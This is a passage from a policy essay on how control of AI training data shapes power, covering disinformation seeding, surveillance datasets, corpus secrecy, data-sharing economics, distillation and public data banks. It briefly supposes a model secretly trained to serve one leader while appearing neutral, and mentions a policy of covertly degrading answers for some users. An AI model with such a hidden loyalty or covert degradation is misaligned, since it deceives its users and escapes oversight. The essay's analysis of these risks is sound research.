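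Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much smaller effect in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. Four chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in 5% of their answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. The references mostly appeared when reliable outlets had written little on the subject. Much of the gap between the two findings is probably due to differences in the questions, since a chatbot asked to write an article promoting a false claim is more likely to repeat it.

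Neither test shows that Pravda articles influenced a model's training, because chatbots can also find them by searching the web. Li and colleagues tested this second route by giving models state media articles about territorial disputes to use as sources. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the models were given, most strongly when the articles were in English. A publisher could therefore influence answers without waiting for a developer to train a new model.

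Developers can filter out propaganda if they look for it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European model, describes removing Russian state propaganda by source and by topic, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses competing views. Such filters are reasonable, but they also let the developer decide which views count as propaganda.

### Datasets that can identify people

Training often requires officials to combine records that different agencies hold. For example, a government that wants a model to predict which small businesses will fail to repay their loans would have to match each owner's tax, court and licensing records, usually by an identity number. A police officer could then use the combined records to look up one person's debts, lawsuits and business partners without using the model.

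China's plan for industry datasets covers public security and social credit, the system that records whether people and companies obey laws and pay debts. In an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, Hoffman argues that the datasets will make both more effective. The plan encourages data exchanges to sell live connections to datasets as well as copies. A live connection lets the user follow changes in someone's record instead of seeing only what it contained on one date.

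Hoffman also traces the plan's principle of keeping files "physically distributed but logically centralized" to 2015, when a government network already connected 118 central bodies. Security agencies' legal right to demand data predates the plan too. AI training gives officials a new reason and budget to merge records that agencies had kept apart, but it didn't create the surveillance system. Hoffman calls progress on merging social credit records uneven.

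Many of the datasets, such as a steel mill's temperature logs, can't be used to identify anyone. Hoffman gives good evidence that the plan has policing purposes and that the law allows access to the data, but documents no case in which police used a dataset built for AI training to catch someone.

To show the same thing in a democracy, one would need evidence that a government had merged personal records to train a model, that police then searched those records for individuals, and that no court or other independent body had to approve. That evidence could come from contracts, access logs and court filings. One American case has some of these features. In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to share records more freely, and in April the Internal Revenue Service agreed to give immigration officers taxpayers' addresses. A federal judge blocked the sharing in November. The records weren't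 for AI training, but the case shows that a democratic government can also use data for a new purpose, and that a court can stop it.

Surveillance could weaken the same checks inside a state, because merged records might let a ruler find opponents with far fewer police and informers. This is plausible, but nobody has yet measured this effect for datasets made for AI.

### Keeping a capability from rivals

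Refusing to share a corpus can keep competitors from building an equivalent model, which can affect whether a few firms dominate a market. The clearest example is ambiguous, though, because the legal search startup ROSS got around Thomson Reuters's refusal to license its headnotes. ROSS blamed its later closure on the cost of the resulting copyright lawsuit, which suggests that the litigation did more damage than the lack of data.

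Refusing to share a corpus works for long only if rivals can't get equivalent data elsewhere or learn the skill from the model's answers. A company that sells access to its chatbot can hardly stop rivals from learning from its answers. A bank that trains a fraud detector on its own transactions and uses it only internally could prevent both, but this would give it an advantage in banking, not over AI developers.

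Ukraine's battlefield footage is the closest example among states of a corpus that gives its owner an advantage others can't copy, because no peacetime army can record the same thing and the public can't query the models trained on it. But no one has published a comparison of targeting models trained with and without the footage, so the size of the military advantage is unknown.

A developer can also publish a model and keep the corpus private. Anyone can adapt an open-weight model, but without its training data nobody else can remove a source they distrust and retrain the model from scratch.

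### Hiding what a model learned from

Developers of widely used open models now disclose their training data less often. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Part of the fall probably reflects a change in what people download, since the most downloaded models used to be mostly small ones that classify text and images.

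OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training corpora of their leading closed models. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, major developers averaged 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. AI2, by contrast, publishes both the training data and the parameters of its OLMo models.

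Without the corpus, outsiders have to infer what a model learned from. Waight and colleagues could search CulturaX directly, but for GPT-4o they could only show that the model completed certain phrases. That suggests the phrases were in its training corpus, but doesn't show how much state media the corpus contained or whether OpenAI had tried to remove it. Outsiders also can't search for planted documents or check whether a model had already seen its test questions, and authors have trouble proving that a developer used their books.

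The summaries that the EU now requires will help only a little. The template asks developers to list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected. The list could show that a developer had crawled China's official news agency, but it would be less useful for finding scripted articles on other sites, where most of the matches in CulturaX were.

Companies have reasons for secrecy other than hiding misconduct, since publishing a corpus would help competitors and copyright plaintiffs and might expose personal information. As a compromise, approved auditors could search a corpus without copying it. They would also need to see the post-training data, because much of the censorship in Chinese models seems to come from that stage.

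When a model's parameters are public, outsiders can run some checks on it even if its training corpus is secret. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes researchers who retrained DeepSeek-R1 on factual answers to questions it had avoided, which reduced its political refusals while preserving its reasoning ability. Developers of closed models have let customers retrain some of their models on examples the customers choose, but only through a hosted service that keeps the parameters hidden.

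Secrecy makes it easier for a small group to escape the checks inside a company or a state. In the most serious case, someone with access to a corpus would train a model that appears neutral but serves one leader. No one has publicly identified such a model in use. But when outsiders can inspect neither the training data nor the parameters, their failure to find a hidden loyalty is weak evidence that there isn't one.

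## Whether competition for data spreads power or concentrates it

Developers keep their training data secret partly because rivals would use it. Economists have worked out when this concern leads companies to withhold data that others could also use, and when companies collect more data than is good for the people it describes.

### Why companies keep data from each other

Jones and Tonetti modelled an economy in which every purchase generates data that can improve products. The record of a trip in a Tesla, for example, can help both Tesla's software and Waymo's. One firm's use of a record doesn't leave less for others, so people are better off when many firms use the same records, until the loss of privacy outweighs the benefit.

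The model's key assumption is that a firm that sells its data is more likely to lose its market to a competitor. In the numerical example, a firm that sold all of its data would survive about five years on average. When a new firm takes over a product, the old firm's owners lose but society does not, so firms sell far less data than would be best for everyone. In the table, a welfare score of 0.925 means people are as badly off as they would be in the best case with 7.5% less consumption.

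| Who decides how firms use data | Share the firm itself uses | Share other firms use | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A planner who wants the best overall result | 56% | 56% | 1 |
| Consumers, who own their data | 49% | 49% | 0.995 |
| Firms, which own the data | 100% | 13% | 0.925 |
| A law that bans data sales | 100% | 0% | 0.396 |

Jones and Tonetti offer these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. A ban does so badly because every firm in the model can learn from every other firm's records, an assumption that fits self-driving cars better than a whole economy. The result for firms also depends on how risky it is to sell data. If the risk were close to zero, firms would sell more data than the planner would want.

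In the model, data is also a free by-product of sales, which fits chat logs better than expert-made data. Developers pay extra for exclusive training environments because rivals can't use them, so a rule that forced developers to share could leave everyone with less data.

### Why platforms collect too much from people

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) rests on the assumption that one person's data reveals something about others. Suppose a platform has two users so alike that data about one describes the other almost perfectly. Knowing about each user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values privacy at 0.5 and the second at 3.

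The platform can easily buy the first user's data, which tells it almost everything about the second user. The second user then has little privacy left to protect and sells for next to nothing. That sale reveals the first user's information too, so the price of that user's data also falls to almost zero. The platform gains 2 and the users lose 3.5 worth of privacy, for a net loss of 1.5. A low price for data therefore doesn't show that people care little about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

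The two models are compatible, since companies can take too much data from people and then share too little of it with each other. But the second model weakens the remedy that Jones and Tonetti draw from the first. In their *Consumers should own their data*, drivers who own their records could sell them to Tesla and its competitors. This assumes that people's privacy depends on their own sales. If their neighbours' sales already reveal information about them, drivers would still get very little for their data, although more companies would have it.

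Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could instead remove whatever each person's data reveals about other people before passing it to the platform. People would then have to trust the intermediary with their original data.

### Two developers, and a third that copies them

*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) presents a simple model for working out why developers hoard data. In the model, a company's sales depend on how many customers try its product and what share of them it satisfies, and better products attract more customers.

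Suppose developers A and B have equally large corpora with different contents. Each developer's model satisfies 60% of the customers who try it, and would satisfy 70% if it learned from both corpora. There are 1,000 customers, and the number who choose each model is proportional to the square of its success rate.

| | Sales by A | Sales by B | Sales by C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither shares | 300 | 300 | not in the market |
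| Only A shares | 254 | 404 | not in the market |
| Both share | 350 | 350 | not in the market |
| Neither shares, C distils from both | 189 | 189 | 240 |
| Only A shares, C distils from both | 170 | 270 | 216 |
| Both share, C distils from both | 245 | 245 | 196 |

Without C, both developers would gain from swapping data. But if B keeps its data, A loses 46 sales by sharing, and if B shares, A makes 54 more sales by keeping its own. A therefore does better by keeping its data whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Each ends up with 300 sales when it could have had 350.

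A binding contract to exchange the data would solve this. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that their model always has some contract that leaves every firm better off. In practice, such deals are less common than this result suggests. In a passage quoted in *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference* (2024), the European Commission complained that data sharing between companies "has not taken off at sufficient scale", partly because companies fear losing their competitive edge.

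One reason is that the model leaves out price competition. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, study firms that also compete on price or output. They find that sharing data becomes less attractive as the firms' products become more similar, but more attractive as the learning task becomes harder. Chatbots are close substitutes, so their developers have little reason to share data with each other, except perhaps for very difficult skills.

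Even a successful data-sharing contract might not spread power. Colin-Mourre and colleagues recommend one that gives every firm the same percentage gain and doesn't reward firms for hiding part of their data. Under this contract, the firm that starts with the most data receives everyone else's. All the products improve, but the other firms receive only enough data to keep market shares in the same proportion as before.

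Now suppose a third developer, C, trains on the answers of both models. C's model satisfies 65% of its customers, more than either of the other two, because it has learned from both. A and B each lose 37% of their sales, and C overtakes them. Hoarding the corpora no longer protects A and B, because C can learn part of what their models learned from the corpora by training on the models' answers. A and B still have a reason not to share with each other, but it is about half as strong. If B shares, A now gains 25 sales by withholding its data, down from 54.

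C's arrival gives customers a better model than either A's or B's, but it also reduces the reward for collecting data.

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) analyzes competition between an established developer and a second developer that copies its model. Users gain from having a better second model to choose from. If the established developer can reliably detect copying, a large enough penalty stops the copying completely, but the developer can then charge monopoly prices and users lose. If it can't detect copying, it can release a cheaper model distilled from its own, which preserves some competition.

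The strongest argument for penalties is that the threat of copying could discourage companies from building models. Sen and colleagues' results don't show whether it would, because they assume the established developer's model already exists.

### The case that competition spreads power

Competition leads developers to pay for data that otherwise wouldn't exist, such as worked legal problems and simulated offices, and vendors then sell much of it to several developers. Competition also lowers prices, and developers that trail the leaders often publish their models to win users. No company or state holds all the useful data, so none can cut everyone else off. Will Depue makes the argument about new data but also expects lasting advantages from it. From the New World's essay makes the argument about rivals catching up.

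In *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) argues that only the United States and China are racing to lead in AI. Other countries can get AI that is good enough for most strategic purposes, because open-weight models catch up with the leading ones within months. Späth calls this the great equaliser, but only "for now". It could end if the leading companies find a way to stop others from copying their models. Countries that rely on open models still depend on foreign chips and cloud services. Späth thinks almost no state can avoid this, so governments should choose and diversify their suppliers.

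Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that competition between a few closed companies is not enough. He compares AI with the internet, where open protocols let anyone build a business without permission. He fears that researchers will soon need a job at one of a few companies to work on the best models. As an example, he cites an Anthropic policy, withdrawn after criticism, that could silently worsen answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems.

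Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that open models won't spread power much if closed models stay ahead, or if only companies with plenty of capital can profit from open ones. So far the best open models have stayed only months behind closed ones, which weakens the first objection but not the second. The supply of open models also depends on a few companies and on Chinese export policy.

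### The case that competition concentrates power

The privacy objection, from Acemoglu and colleagues, is that customers in ordinary markets can protect themselves by switching companies, but switching does little for someone whose friends' data already reveals their private information. Competition for training data also gives companies a reason to weaken their privacy promises, as Anthropic did for its consumer users in 2025. One reply is that companies still compete on privacy for business customers, but individual users rarely have as much bargaining power.

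Vincent and colleagues argue that competition for data leads to enclosure, in which information people used to share freely becomes restricted. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. A reporter can't earn a living from facts that any chatbot can repeat, but a company with a huge customer base can still profit from them because it controls the product that delivers them. Vincent and colleagues therefore expect independent producers to publish less or hide their work, while the largest companies buy or produce information for themselves. They warn that the extreme outcome is a "capital singularity", in which very few owners hold most financial, informational and market power.

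The spread of crawler blocking fits the first part of this prediction. The second part is more doubtful, because developers pay specialists well for new material. The data that sells for almost nothing is mostly information that anyone can already copy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that free collections such as Common Crawl and the Protein Data Bank limit what private sellers can charge, since buyers can use them instead. This keeps data cheap for newcomers but also holds down the income of the people who produce it.

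The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, worries most about companies and the state becoming too close. It argues that talk of an AI arms race with China wins American companies subsidies and protects them from regulation, because it makes critics of the companies seem to be harming the country. Opponents of a federal data protection law and of the 2022 antitrust bills used the arms race argument, and OpenAI later used it in the debate over copyright. People also move between the companies and the government. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, came to the government from the data vendor Scale AI.

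The AI Now Institute concedes that the race argument can also hurt companies. Export controls cost Nvidia and Oracle sales, and the June 2026 order on foreign users disrupted Anthropic's service. Supporters of a close partnership say the danger from abroad is real. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to dominate militarily.

A partnership between the government and AI companies might prevent one state from dominating others while weakening the courts, regulators and competitors that limit power at home. How to weigh these risks depends partly on how large a military advantage data provides, which nobody has measured.

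### The view that data matters little

Researchers at 80,000 Hours and Forethought put more weight on automation, which could free a small group from needing other people's cooperation. Automation would also shift income from workers to the owners of companies and machines, who are far fewer. Competition between developers wouldn't prevent either change, since ten companies selling automated labour could replace as many workers as one. If AI also takes over AI research, the first company to automate it might improve its models so quickly that others can't catch up.

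Jones and Tonetti's rough figures support this view. They guess that data accounts for no more than 5% of the economy's output, with 10% as an upper limit. Wages account for more than half. Even controlling all data would therefore be worth less than controlling the systems that replace labour.

But developers need data to automate work in the first place. A model learns to prepare accounts by training on records of how accountants do it, which is why developers pay vendors billions of dollars a year for data. Data therefore influences which jobs AI takes over first and which companies profit. It also gives workers some bargaining power, but only until the model has learned the skill they are selling.

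Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with much less computing power, partly by training on the answers of American models. Data can therefore partly make up for a shortage of chips.

In the most extreme outcome, a small group no longer needs anyone else's cooperation. Automation explains how this could happen more convincingly than competition for data does. A ruler would need enough capable AI systems that obey orders, and could train them on data that others also have. Data matters more to smaller shifts in power, such as a company's hold on a market or a government's influence over what chatbots say about it.

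### Public data banks

Court orders to share search data and compulsory licences force data owners to give competitors access. Public data banks instead give smaller developers a separate supply. *Unlocking AI for All* (Frazier, 2024) proposes that governments or international bodies collect good training data and lend it only to qualifying startups and researchers. Big companies could still buy data or use their own.

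A legislature would have to fund the bank, and data owners would have to contribute voluntarily or be legally required to. Frazier suggests that an independent authority host it, because a government that held all the data might use it for other purposes. The bank would also have to decide when a startup has become too big to qualify, and whether users must publish their research or pay a share of later income. A large company could get around the size limit by buying a startup that had access, unless the bank's terms prevented it.

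Data banks do little about the cost of chips. Frazier cites the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's estimate that many AI companies spend more than 80% of the money they raise on computing. At that rate, a startup that raised $100 million would have less than $20 million left for everything else, and free data could save it only part of that. Konwinski proposes a research commons that would also provide computing power, paid for by governments, donors and companies. He admits that it could not match the largest developers' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards ideas those developers overlook.

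Several public collections already exist:

- The Alliance for Language Technologies, an EU project, collects text and speech in European languages. By October 2024, more than 16 countries had pledged to help build a central platform.
- Mozilla's Common Voice gathers recordings from volunteers, which is useful for languages that companies neglect.
- The US government's Data.gov is open to developers, but officials did not collect its datasets for training AI.
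- India's AIKosh had little use in its first year.

The Protein Data Bank remains the best evidence that a shared collection can make a new kind of model possible. But none of these examples shows that a data bank has reduced the largest developers' share of the market. Frazier accepts that each addition of data helps less than the last, and so recommends giving startups enough data for a particular purpose instead of trying to match the largest developers. A bank of medical images or Estonian speech is therefore more promising than another large archive of web pages.

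### Collective bargaining by people who produce information

A single writer has almost no influence over a developer with trillions of tokens. Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form groups that negotiate for their members. The groups could demand payment, reports on how developers use the data, or limits on what the resulting models may do.

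Members would have to keep their work away from crawlers, since developers won't pay for data they can take for free. Competition authorities would also have to allow joint pricing, because competitors who set prices together normally break antitrust law. Vincent and colleagues therefore want officials to publish safe harbours, rules that describe what such groups may lawfully do. Finally, developers would have to agree to negotiate.

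Developers may not need to license training data. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even publishers have little leverage if developers can do without licences. Owners of ordinary text also have little leverage, because losing a small share of it hardly affects a large model. A group has more influence if it holds something developers can't replace, such as current news.

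Existing deals mostly bypass individual creators. Of 73 data deals listed in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026), only six mention sharing revenue with contributors. Musicians complain that record labels are negotiating with AI companies without consulting them, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). Journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde are an exception. Their union won them 25% of the newspaper's licensing revenue by bargaining with the newspaper rather than the AI developer, which may be more practical for people who already have an employer.

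After Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won an agreement that AI-generated text can't reduce a writer's credit or pay and that studios can't require writers to use AI, as Marciniak describes. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of performers. But the writers' agreement did not settle whether studios may train models on writers' scripts, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Studios needed the writers back at work, but an AI developer that already has the scripts doesn't depend on the writers in the same way.

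Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a site that sells photographs by two creators and offers an image generator trained on their work. If the site doesn't have to pay for training, it must keep the weaker creator's sales high enough that she stays, because it loses her training data if she leaves. If it must share its AI revenue, she will stay even if she sells no photographs, so the site raises the price of the creators' photographs and moves customers to the generator.

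In this model, both creators earn more, but customers are worse off and the weaker creator sells nothing. Luo and colleagues assume that one company runs the marketplace and owns the AI, so the result applies better to a stock-photo site than to a newspaper that licenses articles to OpenAI. The model still shows that a payment scheme can raise people's income while making them more dependent on the company that pays them.

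### Agreements between states

Countries find it much easier to pool data than to agree not to take it from each other. Members of the Alliance for Language Technologies can each contribute text in their own languages, and better Latvian speech recognition hardly threatens a Portuguese company. This fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that firms share more willingly when their products differ. Members can also deny future data to a country that breaks the rules. The pledges show that countries are willing to cooperate, but not that any model has improved as a result.

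The United States and China would have to agree on much harder questions, including what counts as improper distillation and which data neither side may buy or collect. At the Chengdu talks in July 2026, Chinese officials made no specific promise. Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but all the useful public text in the world would fit on a few dozen large hard drives, and stealing a copy leaves the original in place.

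A narrower agreement might be easier to enforce. For example, the two governments could each require their own companies to identify themselves when they buy access to foreign models, and share information about false accounts. This would not stop a determined state, but it would address the fraud that American companies complain about without requiring either country to give up distillation. Leading developers would gain the most, though, so China would probably want something in return, such as access to chips.
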